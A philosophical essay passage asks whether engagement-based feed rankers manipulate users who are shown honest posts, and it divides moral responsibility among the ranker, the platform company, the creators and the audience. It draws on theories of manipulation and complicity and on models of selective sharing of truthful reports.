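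Green also differs from the ranker because she both chooses the arguments and makes them. A voter who believes her is relying on someone who would have argued the opposite if the polls had been different, whereas Noor relies on Ana, who would have written the same post whatever the polls or the ranker favoured. A closer comparison would split Green's work between a speechwriter who believes every word she writes and a campaign manager who doesn't care whether the speeches are right and sends out the ones that win the most votes. If the manager manipulates voters, he does it with honest speeches, and the speechwriter manipulates nobody.

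### When the author and the selector want different things

Separating the two jobs gives four combinations, depending on who wants to show the audience good reasons.

| | The selector chooses in order to reveal reasons | The selector does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The author writes in order to reveal reasons** | A colleague sends Noor Ana's post because it explains the evidence clearly | The ranker puts Ana's post first on Noor's screen |
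| **The author does not** | A history teacher shows her class a propaganda film in order to explain how it works | The ranker puts Cal's post first on the typical user's screen |

Ben doesn't fit neatly into either row, because he wants readers to see the reasons but chose his opening line for reach. Hardly anyone would accuse the colleague of manipulation, and critics of feeds have the typical user's screen in mind. People will probably disagree about Noor's screen, and the teacher's case helps explain why.

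The propaganda film's makers wanted to move audiences without giving them reasons, but it would be strange to accuse the teacher who shows it of manipulating her pupils. So someone who shows a work doesn't automatically share its author's indifference to reasons. Likewise, it seems, a selector doesn't automatically share the author's good intentions. The ranker's choice has to be judged separately, and it did not choose Ana's post because of the reasons the post gives. This supports Klenk, who judges an influence by what explains the choice of means.

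But the teacher also stops the film, points out its tricks and tells the class who paid for it. If she played it and left the room, the pupils would get ordinary propaganda, and her good purpose would do little for them. What matters to the pupils is what reaches them, and by that standard the ranker does well in Noor's case, because she receives Ana's explanation unchanged. The teacher example therefore doesn't settle the dispute. It shows that we can judge a selector by its purpose or by what its audience receives, and that the two judgments differ when the author and the selector want different things.

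Even accurate information can steer people, because somebody chose it over something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to think about health when they would otherwise have thought about taste. Similarly, Ana's post makes Noor think about one painkiller instead of the other things in her feed. A long run of honest posts can mislead if somebody selects them badly, but Noor has read only one post, and nothing in it misleads her about the drug.

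### Reasons to believe and reasons to reply

Klenk's conditions concern reasons for a particular behaviour, b, so anyone who says that the ranker manipulates Noor must also say what it manipulates her into doing. Ana wants Noor to believe her post. Suppose she writes that the drug roughly doubles the risk of stomach bleeding in people over 65, and describes the trials that found this. Those trials are reasons to believe the claim. The ranker, however, selects for likes, replies and shares, and on many platforms for viewing time as well. Whether it reveals reasons to Noor depends on whether reasons to believe Ana are also reasons to like, share, reply to or keep viewing her post.

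A post's content sometimes gives a user good reasons to engage with it. Noor's older patients may be taking the drug, which gives her a reason to read the post. Klenk finds no comparable reasons for watching in YouTube's "watch next" feature. Noor also has a reason to share the post if her colleagues have similar patients.

Replying is different, because a post that settles the matter leaves Noor with little to add. She has a reason to reply if Ana has left something out, such as the fact that the trials excluded patients on blood thinners, or a dose Noor wants to ask about. So making the case for a belief more complete can weaken the case for replying. Ana's evidence also gives Noor no reason to stay on the app, since it gives her a reason to close it and check which of her patients take the drug.

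In his later paper, Klenk widens b to anything the target might do, think or feel. The definition then covers Ana's aim, and she plainly meets the standard, because she wants readers to believe something and reveals the reasons for it. The wider definition doesn't give the ranker any aim concerning Noor's beliefs. Strictly applied, then, the indifference account implies that the ranker manipulates Noor into replying and staying, and that nobody manipulates her into her current belief about the drug. That is much easier to accept than the claim that the ranker manipulated her with an honest argument. It also makes the offence smaller, since she can complain only about a reply and some of her time.

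A critic of feeds who applies this distinction to Noor must also apply it to the typical user. The ranker has no aim concerning his beliefs either. If he comes away with a false belief about the painkiller, that belief is only a by-product of ranking for replies, and on the strict reading the ranker did not manipulate him into it. The charge of manipulation fits Cal a little better. He gets the reach he wants by making readers afraid or angry, so he does aim to make them feel something, and he doesn't care whether they have reason to feel it. He manipulates them into the fear. The false belief that comes with it may do the most harm, but nobody need have aimed at it.

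A company that knows its feed spreads false beliefs can't excuse itself by pointing out that it only wanted replies. The complaint against it is about foreseeable harm, though, and would apply equally to a company whose feed spread false beliefs by mistake. It doesn't support the claim that showing Noor a true and well-supported post is manipulation.

### What Noor can weigh for herself

The simplest defence of the ranker is that Noor sees Ana's reasons and can judge them. She could reject the evidence, look up the trials or ask a pharmacist she knows. The ranker has real power over whether she sees the evidence, but it doesn't affect how strong the evidence is or how she assesses it, so if anyone has changed her mind about the painkiller, it is Ana.

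This fits the bypassing account. In their Cardiff University post, Pepp and colleagues object that their imaginary Instagram algorithm never prompts viewers to consider whether they want to spend their time on insurrection videos, and relies on gut reactions to keep them scrolling. Noor stops to think and asks a sensible question. If the ranker shows her drug trials because she responds this way, it relies on her judgment rather than bypassing it.

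That means the recommendation isn't manipulative, but the ranker may still manipulate how long Noor stays on the app. It also didn't prompt her to consider how she wanted to spend her time. Suppose she means to look at the app for twenty minutes. It shows her a series of honest posts about drug trials, and she stays for an hour because she finds it hard not to correct mistakes in the comments. If the ranker keeps supplying such posts partly because they hold her for longer than she would choose on reflection, it meets the conditions of the bypassing account and manipulates her into staying, even though each post gives her good reasons for what it says.

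Robert Noggle's recently revised view leads to a similar division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgment. Noor's belief about the drug is not a mistake, but staying on the app for the last forty minutes may be. Whether this amounts to manipulation would still depend on whether a ranker can induce mistakes in the relevant sense. But the case shows that an honest post can be part of a manipulative pattern even if no one doubts what it says.

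### Whether a lucky result leaves a complaint

Even if Noor's belief is true and her reasons are good, she might object to having got them from a system that was indifferent to both. Klenk considers a similar complaint in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. In *Othello*, Iago plants false evidence that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello believes it. If she really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain that he came to it in a bad way. Klenk concludes that a belief is manipulated because of its origin, not its content. On his account, people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and the injustice can be trivial. Manipulative influence is one such injustice, so Noor could argue that the ranker's indifference makes her belief about the painkiller manipulated, even though it is harmless.

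Othello's belief is true by coincidence, because the evidence that convinced him is false. If he found out what Iago had done, he ought to stop believing in Desdemona's guilt until he had better evidence. Noor, by contrast, could learn everything about the ranker and have no reason to change her mind, since the trials still support what Ana wrote. A closer parallel to her case would be an Iago who wants to ruin Othello and arranges for him to overhear Desdemona's real confession. Othello could hate Iago for that and still be right to believe what he heard.

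The philosopher Massimo Renzo's view, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, captures this difference. He holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo is writing about action, but the idea can be extended to belief. In Klenk's variant, Othello believes the right thing for the wrong reason. Noor's belief is right and she holds it for the right reason, so she has no complaint of this kind about it.

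She may have a different complaint, that she was exposed to a risk. Suppose a doctor prescribes whatever drug the manufacturer pays him to prescribe, and for one patient it happens to be the right one, so she recovers. When she learns about the payments, she has no reason to regret taking the drug, but she can fairly object that he would have prescribed the wrong one for the same fee. Noor is in a similar position if the same formula would have put Cal first after a night shift.

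However, the patient's complaint depends on what doctors owe their patients, and it is less clear what a platform owes its users. Klenk's argument has the same gap, because he treats indifference as an injustice insofar as there are norms that require people to take care to reveal reasons to one another. Such norms plausibly apply to Iago, who poses as Othello's friend. They would apply more strictly to a company that presented its feed as a source of medical advice than to one that offered a way to pass the time. Without an argument that users are entitled to a ranker that takes account of reasons, the comparison with the doctor shows only that Noor shouldn't rely on the feed, not that it wronged her.

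### The bookseller

If the ranker manipulates Noor by showing her a good post, a bookseller seems to manipulate customers by putting a good book in the window because it sold well last week. She wants people to buy something and doesn't ask whether the display shows them any reason to. Klenk anticipates this objection for sellers in general, and admits that his account counts a great many economic interactions as manipulative. He replies, as he does elsewhere, that manipulative influence need not be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further. He counts as manipulation many of the small influences that smooth over awkward moments between people, and denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

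The bookseller shows everyone the same window, and she counts purchases, which people usually make after looking at the book and its price. A ranker can choose different posts for each user and count replies, which people can send in a moment of irritation. A purchase therefore tends to reflect the person's own decision more than an angry reply does. That difference matters on the bypassing account, but it doesn't help Klenk, whose conditions the bookseller meets as easily as the ranker does.

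### Which verdicts depend on the account

Ana doesn't manipulate Noor on any of the four accounts. She openly shows Noor the evidence for what she wants her to believe, she isn't trying to trick her, and the post doesn't bypass Noor's judgment. The ranker's decision to promote the post doesn't change this. None of the accounts makes showing Ana's post to Noor more manipulative than showing Cal's to the typical user, and on the bypassing account it is probably less so. On the other three, the quality of the promoted post doesn't affect whether the ranker manipulates, so Ana's honesty can't be used to defend the ranker, nor Cal's dishonesty to criticize it.

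Whether the ranker manipulates Noor at all depends on the account. On the intent-to-trick account it doesn't, and on the hidden-influence account it may, just as with the typical user. On the indifference account it manipulates her into replying, though not into believing Ana. On the bypassing account it doesn't manipulate her, provided she replies because she has thought about the post and stays no longer than she would choose to on reflection.

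## Dividing responsibility between the ranker, the company, the creator and the audience

Of the three people who posted about the painkiller, Ana is the easiest to judge, because openly showing readers the evidence isn't manipulation on any of the four accounts. Cal is nearly as easy, because he doesn't care whether readers have a reason to react, which makes him a manipulator on the indifference account. He is also a manipulator on the bypassing account if he works for reactions that his readers would not choose on reflection, and on the hidden-influence account if readers think he cares about the drug. He may not count as one on Noggle's account, which requires an intention to trick, because he could truthfully say that he doesn't mind whether his readers end up right or wrong about the painkiller. That defense is weaker when applied to the fear he causes, because he tries to frighten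 readers as much as he can, and this will usually be more than the facts warrant.

### Ben's first line

Ben is harder to judge, because he means what he says but chose his frightening first line for its reach. Klenk says the attention economy, in which everyone online competes for people's limited attention, encourages users to pick a more crass or controversial image over another. He thinks this may count as manipulative even if the users have no bad intentions. Ben makes the same kind of choice with his first line. He would leave it out if he could be sure that people would read the evidence anyway, so he doesn't seem to include it to reveal reasons.

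But a teacher who bangs on her desk before explaining the fire drill isn't giving the class a reason for anything either. She does it so that they will hear the reasons, and nobody would call that manipulation. Ben can defend himself the same way. He is competing with Cal, and the typical user sees Ana's plain post last, even though they would most probably like it.

Whether this defence works depends on what Ben would do if he learned that, of every 100 people who see his post, 80 read only the first line and leave frightened, while 20 go on to the evidence. If he would rewrite the line, he was using it to lead people to the evidence, but if he would keep it because the post is spreading well, he is becoming more like Cal. Most people in his position never see such figures, and failing to check is a less serious fault than not caring whether readers reach the evidence.

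The creator's responsibility also depends on the wording of the post. In *Online manipulation and agential risk*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt imagine uploading their paper to Academia.edu, which uses an author's keywords to decide which researchers see a paper in their feeds. They find it a bit harsh to say that the author has manipulated a researcher who finds the paper this way, but less harsh if the author added irrelevant keywords only to collect views. By that standard, "this drug can make your stomach bleed" is like a relevant keyword, since it is alarming but true, while "Doctors are hiding this from you" would be like an irrelevant one. Ben manipulates to the extent that his first line promises something the evidence below it doesn't support, or that he would keep the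 line even if he knew that readers stop there.

### Five possible verdicts on a feed

Judging the creators doesn't settle who manipulated the typical user, who read Cal's post because the ranker put it first. Five answers are possible, and each fits some feeds better than others.

In some feeds, only the ranker or the company that runs it could be manipulating the user. Suppose 1,000 people post truthfully about taking a painkiller. Ten had a stomach bleed, and the other 990 had no trouble. The posts about bleeding draw the most replies, so the ranker shows those ten to a user who sees only ten posts on the subject, and he concludes that the drug is very dangerous. A random choice of ten would usually have included no bleeds. None of the ten patients manipulated him, so if anyone did, it was the ranker or the company.

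A similar case occurred in politics, with people choosing what to amplify. Pham, Rubel and Castro, in another chapter of the same book, describe a protest in Trinidad and Tobago that began when a pensioner, Percy Villafana, crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. The gesture spread on Facebook as the "Do So" movement. Before the 2010 election, Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, promoted the movement with graffiti that appeared to come from young people. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, later explained in a sales presentation that the firm expected young Afro-Caribbean people to join in by not voting, while young Indo-Caribbean people would vote as their parents told them. He claimed that this swung the election by about 6%, though he was known for exaggerating. In public he said the firm had only highlighted a protest against corruption.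 Pham and colleagues find this argument surprisingly hard to resist because the movement was genuine, and they describe the firm's work as a distorted amplification of it. The firm, not Villafana, manipulated people with his gesture. Unlike an engagement ranker, though, the firm also produced its own material and had a plan.

In other feeds, only the creator manipulates anyone. If the typical user follows Cal, and Cal's post is the newest, the ranker may have chosen it in an indifferent way, but a newest-first feed would have shown this user the same post.

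On the original screen, where the user doesn't follow Cal, the indifference account implies that Cal and the ranker each manipulate the user separately. Cal plays on the user's fear, the ranker gets the user to reply, and either would continue if the other stopped. They are like a salesman who exaggerates and a shop that plays slow music to keep customers inside.

The effect can also depend on both the ranker and the creator. Many feeds show only the beginning of a long post. Ben writes his first line so that people will read on, and the ranker shows the post to people who are likely to react. Many of them react to the line without reaching the evidence, so they get the fear without the reasons for it. A friend to whom Ben showed the whole post would have got both, and a ranker with only Ana's posts to choose from would have frightened nobody. The bypassing account, which concerns why a feature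 is there, fits this case well. Ben's line is there because such lines spread, and they spread because the ranker favours posts that people react to. Ben and the ranker produce the effect jointly only in the sense that it needed both, since they share no intention.

Finally, the user may have been manipulated by nobody in particular. Cappuccio and colleagues defend a version of this view. They argue that a machine can't manipulate, because even someone who manipulates unwittingly does so by doing something else intentionally, and machines do nothing intentionally. They don't think the engineers manipulate either. On their view, the algorithms make manipulation possible, much as the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* is said to make infected mice less wary of cats. The manipulation itself consists of many users' posts, replies and shares, which the algorithms detect and reinforce until opinions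 move in a direction nobody chose. They see people like Cal as opportunists who exploit the shift in opinion without controlling it.

This is an example of distributed agency, in which an outcome comes from many agents' acts and no single act accounts for it. Cappuccio and colleagues compare it to collective action. However, the people who reply to Cal aren't acting together any more than drivers in a traffic jam are, and we don't say that a jam manipulates the people it delays. Manipulation requires more than a bad result of many acts.

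### Behaviour that an injustice explains

Klenk proposes such an addition in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He requires, as he did for Othello, that an injustice explain the person's behaviour in the right way, but nobody need have acted manipulatively. An example he takes from the philosopher David Enoch shows what the "right way" excludes. Kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she develops a passion for playing. The kidnapping caused her passion, but she could have acquired it in similar circumstances without any injustice, for instance during a long illness at home. Klenk therefore denies that her passion is manipulated. Othello's belief in Desdemona's guilt is different because it depends on the wrong Iago did him.

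Klenk also considers a chess game in which Iago feigns an attack on one side of the board, so that Othello defends the wrong side and loses. Klenk argues that Othello was fooled but not manipulated, because Iago kept to the rules and did him no injustice. Cal might use the same argument, claiming that everyone on a social network is competing for attention. But unlike Othello, who chose to play chess, the typical user never agreed to treat advice about medicines as moves in a game.

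The account allows for injustices that nobody commits. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives the example of women in the 1970s who suffered sexual harassment but had no shared term for it, which kept them from making sense of their own experience. No particular person was responsible for the gap. Klenk thinks that technology can contribute to injustices in a similar way. He supposes that people are entitled to the truth, and infers that a recommender that makes false beliefs more likely contributes to violating that entitlement. If this violation explains why a user believes an election was rigged, the user's belief is manipulated, even if software can't manipulate.

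Whether the typical user was manipulated depends on what he is entitled to. The ten honest patients respected his right not to be lied to. A right to the truth, or to a fair sample of what others have said, is much stronger, and Klenk assumes it without argument. Without such a right, a user who overestimates the danger is unlucky or hasty but not manipulated.

The account also seems to cover too much. A robber who threatens a man with a knife does him an injustice, and the man hands over his wallet only because of it. This meets Klenk's condition, but it is a standard case of coercion, which Klenk treats as a different kind of influence. He also writes that if a city's low underpasses keep some citizens from the public beach, the architecture manipulates them. It seems more natural to say that the city shuts them out, since they may understand very well why they can't get there. Narrowing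 the account would mean adding a condition about the kind of influence, such as that it gets around people's judgment, and this leads back to the disputes about manipulating. The distinction between manipulating and being manipulated still holds, though, and the typical user can have a justified complaint before anyone has worked out whom it is against.

### The company behind the ranker

Pepp and colleagues think the ranker itself is often the manipulator, but they don't absolve the company. In a Cardiff University post, they write that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms. The company is like the owner of a dog that bites, who has to know the dog and keep it on a lead.

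*Manipulative machines* gives a practical reason for calling the algorithm a manipulator. One purpose of the concept of manipulation is to help prevent harmful influence, which it does best if it picks out things that exert such influence repeatedly and systematically. Regulators also find it easier to assess how an algorithm affects people than to prove what an engineer intended. A sceptic can reply that usefulness to regulators doesn't show who manipulates, and that a government can regulate harmful rankings whatever it calls them. Cappuccio and colleagues worry that blaming technology turns it into a scapegoat. They compare AI systems to a waiter who brings one menu and makes suggestions on the restaurant's instructions. If the fish is bad, the authorities should pursue whoever bought it, cooked it or instructed the waiter.

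The waiter comparison supports a harsher verdict on the company than Cappuccio and colleagues reach. They write that algorithms merely amplify what users already feel, but the company, not its users, instructed the waiter by deciding that a reply should count ten times as much as a like.

*When Curation Becomes Creation* (2021) describes a proposal by two members of Congress, Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski, to go further and treat the company as a creator. The proposal would reclassify platforms that use an algorithm to rank or recommend as "information content providers", which in American law means anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information online. The article compares curation to *Paul's Boutique*, a Beastie Boys album built largely from samples of other people's records. The comparison suits the feed as a whole better than a single post, because the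 company's software alone put together the sequence that the typical user saw, but it didn't write Cal's sentences.

Holding "the company" responsible also needs defending, because a company consists of people who may disagree. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent in its own right if it forms judgments through its own procedures and acts on them. In their view, it can be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand the considerations on each side and controls what it does. They support this with cases in which a group's decision differs from what most members want. Suppose three managers must decide whether to raise the weight on replies, and agree to do so only if replies show that people value the conversation and the extra replies won't come mainly from anger.

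| | People value the conversation | The extra replies won't come mainly from anger | Raise the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the two grounds and follows the result, it raises the weight even though two of the three managers oppose doing so. List and Pettit would say that the company is responsible for the decision, and not only its managers. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* argues against the further idea that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. It argues that if people reasonably decide as individuals, there is no gap between the group's blame and theirs, though there may be a tragedy. The typical user doesn't need to settle this before complaining, because the company has the data on what its weights do and can change them,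 as X has done.

Finding the responsible individuals is harder. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that an outsider can't tell who is responsible for it. Records and testimony can reduce the problem inside a company, but it is worse when the contributors are a company, its software, thousands of creators and millions of readers. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, note that people usually feel anger or disappointment when they learn that someone has manipulated them, but that online manipulation tends to leave them confused, powerless or simply tired of another scandal.

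### Taking part in what others do

Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. Cal takes part in this sense if he joins a platform's payment scheme, because he then knowingly helps the company hold attention and takes a share of the money. He can't excuse himself by saying that someone just as provocative would have taken his place. The company is accountable too, since it runs the scheme. Ana doesn't take part merely by posting on the same platform, just as someone who sends a letter to a newspaper doesn't take part in running it.

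Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less. On their view, people are complicit if they contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. How bad their complicity is depends partly on how serious the wrong is and how much they contributed. If Cal has 2,000 followers and the ranker shows his post to 100,000 people, at least 98,000 of them don't follow him. That is a large contribution, so the company is seriously complicit in Cal's manipulation once it should know what he does. But complicity requires a wrongdoer, so this view doesn't cover the case of the ten honest patients, who did nothing wrong.

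Criminal law in England and the United States has a rule for harm caused through an innocent person. If a man gives a nurse poison and tells her it is medicine, and she gives it to a patient, the law treats him as the poisoner. A company would be in his position if it deliberately used Ana's honest posts to build a newcomer's habit so that it could profit from posts like Cal's later. A company that only wanted replies would not, because the poisoner knows and intends the result. Cal's exploitation of the ranker needs no special rule, because the ranker is a machine. He is responsible in the same way as someone who sets off a fire alarm to empty a theatre.

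Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility covers cases like that of the ten patients, where acts that are harmless in themselves add up to a harm. He proposes to assign full responsibility, by default, to everyone whose acts causally contributed, whatever they intended. He models this on strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for the damage its product causes even if it wasn't careless. Good reasons can override the default, which is meant to make everyone in the network take care. Under this rule, nobody can escape responsibility merely by blaming someone else. But a patient who described her own stomach bleed starts out as responsible as the company. She can't see what else her readers will see, whereas the company can, and it can change the ranking.

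*A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* has a similar problem. It starts from the idea that people can share responsibility for a bad outcome if they were involved in causing it and could have avoided being involved. Suppose Noor stays on the app forty minutes longer than she meant to, partly because of Ana's post. Ana was involved and could have stayed offline, but blaming her would be absurd. Involvement can at most show whose conduct to examine, and their responsibility then depends on what they knew and what they could change.

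The table applies these ideas to the four parties.

| Idea | Ana | Ben | Cal | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part (Kutz) | Not accountable | Accountable only if he joins in to help hold attention | Accountable for the scheme he earns from | Accountable for the scheme it runs |
| Complicity (Lepora and Goodin) | Not complicit | Complicit only if he knowingly helps posts like Cal's succeed | The principal wrongdoer | Complicit if it knows or should know |
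| Acting through an unwitting person | Possibly the unwitting person | Not unwitting about his first line | Responsible for exploiting the ranker | Responsible if it deliberately uses honest posts to trap people |
| Group agency (List and Pettit) | Answers for herself | Answers for himself | Answers for himself | Responsible as a company, beyond its managers |
| Many hands (Thompson) | Easy to clear, since her post is there to read | Hard to assess, since his line is one of very many | Easy to identify, but others resemble him | Responsible staff are hard to identify without records |
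| Distributed responsibility (Floridi) | Responsible by default, with a strong case for release | Responsible by default | Responsible by default | Responsible by default, with little ground for release |

Responsibility doesn't have to take the same form for everyone. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* recommends separating the ways of holding people accountable, so that a manufacturer might owe compensation while a commander loses career prospects. For feeds, this could mean that the company has to test and change its weights, Cal loses his payments, and Ben faces criticism for a misleading line. The ranker gets no penalty. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* reports that many people think praise and blame would mean nothing to a machine. This fits Pepp and colleagues' view, because something can manipulate without being the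 right thing to blame.

### What audiences reward

A defender of the company can say that this overlooks the people who read and reply. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), most rankers go by how similar users engaged with similar posts. So if readers ignored Cal, his score would fall and his posts would disappear from the feed. On this view, the feed gives people what they respond to, and those who dislike the result should blame the audience.

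Some evidence supports this defence. Automated audits, in which a program keeps following a platform's recommendations, have reached increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But studies of real users suggest that most people who reach extreme content get there in other ways, such as links from other sites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who choose among recommendations according to how much they value each item. Blindly following the recommendations led to niche content, but the simulated users rarely picked it when they had a choice, and the recommender could then learn to show it less. Real audiences may restrain a ranker in the same way. This doesn't excuse Cal's feed, however, because he writes provocatively about a common painkiller and people respond to his posts instead of passing them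 over.

The defence is weakest where it treats "what the audience rewards" as independent of the company's choices. The typical user is more likely to like Ana's post than Cal's, but more likely to reply to Cal. The audience therefore rewards Ana if the company counts only likes, and Cal if it gives replies ten times the weight of likes, even though users behave the same way in both cases. When replies have the higher weight, the 91 out of 100 users who don't reply to Cal still see his post first because of the few who might.

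People also aren't voting with their replies unless they know how the replies count. The survey in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) includes a question about whether users have ever liked, commented on or watched something to make the platform recommend it less to other people. On a platform that rewards replies, someone who corrects Cal in the comments to limit his reach helps promote him.

A platform that really left the choice to its audience would look more like a village noticeboard. *Lecture II* (2024), a lecture on the distribution of attention, grants that even putting up a board outside the village shop amplifies whoever pins a notice to it, but contrasts this with actively delivering content to particular members of an audience. People at the board can read whatever they like, whereas a ranker picks a few notices for them.

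Audiences still have some responsibility. *Taxing Meat*, a paper on antibiotic resistance, argues that members of a group responsible for a harm are partly to blame for contributing to it, even if each contribution is imperceptible. Someone who knows that angry replies spread Cal's posts, and replies anyway, is in a similar position. Most of the people who reply don't know this, and some are Cal's victims. Cappuccio and colleagues, who trace much of the problem to existing prejudices and fears, say their view doesn't justify blaming victims. They recommend better education alongside regulation. Blaming the audience doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, just as having a partner doesn't make a thief less guilty.

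### What the theories leave open

People who agree on a theory of responsibility could still disagree about real feeds, because applying the theory depends on empirical facts. One is how much ranking alone changes what people see. Suppose a researcher could hold the set of posts fixed and give some users a ranked feed and others a newest-first one. If the ranked feed contained many more posts that people react to against their own better judgment, the bypassing account would support the charge against the ranker, and the company would be contributing heavily to what Cal does. If the two feeds hardly differed, most of the blame would fall on the creators, and the audience-demand defence would look much stronger.

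That comparison would miss any effect ranking had on the posts before the freeze. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write that recommenders tend to promote creators who drive engagement, and that creators respond by shifting towards formats and topics known to get it, such as emotionally charged or sensational ones. They cite earlier work for this and don't measure the size of the shift. If Ben would have opened a printed newsletter with the same frightening line, he alone is responsible for the line. If he adopted it because his plainer posts kept being ranked low, the company shares responsibility for the line as well as for its reach.

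Responsibility also depends on what creators and companies know. Ben may have worked out that fear spreads, or he may have drifted into writing this way by repeating whatever did well, without noticing why. If the company measured which reactions its weights favoured, found that many came from anger or fear, and kept the weights, it is knowingly complicit in what Cal does. If it never measured them, it failed to take the precautions that Pepp and colleagues demand.

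## Models of selection and of creators who adapt

The company's share of the blame for Ben's frightening first line depends on whether he would have written it anyway. On a real platform, the ranker chooses among posts while creators change what they post in response, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. In a model, we can separate them by first fixing the posts, so that the ranker can only select, and then letting the creators respond.

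### Twenty honest doctors

In this invented example, twenty doctors each give the same painkiller to 10 patients and post how many of them had a side effect.

| Cases among the doctor's 10 patients | Number of doctors | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All doctors | 20 | 20 of 200 (10%) |

A feed that shows only the three most alarming reports includes the doctor with three cases and two of the doctors with two cases. Together they report 7 affected patients out of 30, or 23%. A reader who takes these doctors to be typical will think that side effects are more than twice as common as they are. No doctor misled anyone, and fact-checking the posts wouldn't help because they are all true. Three doctors picked at random would report 10% on average, and fewer than one in a hundred such picks would give a rate as high as 23%.

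The error grows with the number of people posting and shrinks as each report contains more evidence. If 200 doctors posted in the same proportions, ten of them would have seen three cases, and the three most alarming reports would show 9 patients out of 30, or 30%. If each of the twenty doctors had instead treated 100 patients with the same 10% risk, the three most alarming reports would typically show about 15%. An open platform where anyone can post a personal experience has a very large number of very small reports, and both features increase the error.

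The doctors would have written the same posts under any ranking, so the selection rule accounts for the whole gap between 10% and 23%. But an engagement ranker would pick these reports only if readers reacted most to alarming ones. Readers would be misled only if they didn't allow for the selection, which they could do if they knew that the feed had picked the three worst reports out of twenty. Whether a selector of honest posts manipulates anyone still depends on which account of manipulation one accepts, as it did in Noor's case.

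Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, model a similar mechanism in science journalism, which they call extremity bias. The values of events follow a bell curve. A journalist reports only some of the events, but does so truthfully, and a reader estimates the curve from the reports as if they were random draws from it. Which events count as extreme depends on what the public already regards as normal.

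Suppose the events are a city's daily temperatures, measured in standard deviations from what residents consider normal, and the journalist reports only days more than one standard deviation from normal. If the residents are right about what is normal, readers will get the average right but overestimate the variance, at about 2.5 instead of 1. If the true average is half a standard deviation warmer than residents believe, readers will come to think it is about 1.1 standard deviations warmer. An existing misconception thus affects which true events get reported, and those reports create a new misconception. Mohseni and colleagues also find that extremity bias can polarise readers who tend to reject evidence against their own views. They designed the model for journalists but think it extends readily to social media algorithms.

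### Propagandists who share only genuine results

A selector who wants people to believe something false can use the same mechanism. In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised independent research favourable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing and models how well it can work.

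In their model, scientists compare an old treatment, which is known to succeed half the time, with a new one that is slightly better, although they don't know this at first. Each round, the scientists who favour the new treatment test it, and everyone updates their beliefs on their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Policy makers do no research, start out sceptical of the new treatment, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that make the old treatment look better. Everything the propagandist shares is real research by honest scientists. Yet in many simulations the scientists become more than 99% confident of the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite.

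The propagandist depends on studies that come out wrong by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has 10 patients, about 26% of studies will make it look worse than the old one. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one in a thousand will. Selective sharing works better when studies are small, when the treatments differ only slightly, and when policy makers consult few scientists. Adding scientists often makes things worse, as it did with the doctors, because policy makers still listen to the same number of them while the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

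Weatherall and colleagues also consider a propagandist who runs studies of its own and publishes only the favourable ones. With enough money for 1,000 patients, it does best to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the treatment failed. But selective sharing is often more effective, especially when there are many scientists and the question is hard. It is also cheaper and harder to detect. By analogy, a company that wanted to alarm people about painkillers could promote the honest doctors without writing anything or hiring someone like Cal.

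A ranker isn't designed to spread a particular view about painkillers, so it is closer to Weatherall and colleagues' journalists, who distort belief without meaning to, than to their propagandist. One kind of journalist tries to be fair by sharing one result for each side every round. Policy makers still reach the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen two results picked at random. Another kind shares only surprising results, which is more like ranking by engagement. In some settings this led policy makers to the wrong conclusion, but the outcome depended so heavily on the size of the studies that Weatherall and colleagues called it ambiguous. The case that a propagandist misleads policy makers is therefore considerably stronger than the case that an unwitting selector does.

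Both findings also depend on policy makers taking each study's result at face value. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people might protect themselves by allowing for the possibility that someone has filtered the evidence, but they don't model this. In the main version, a policy maker can also count a study twice after hearing of it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist without changing the overall pattern. Weatherall and colleagues say that modelling alone can't establish that selective sharing misled the public about smoking, and they rely on historians' work for that. A similar model of a feed would need support from platform data.

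### Changing who trains the newcomers

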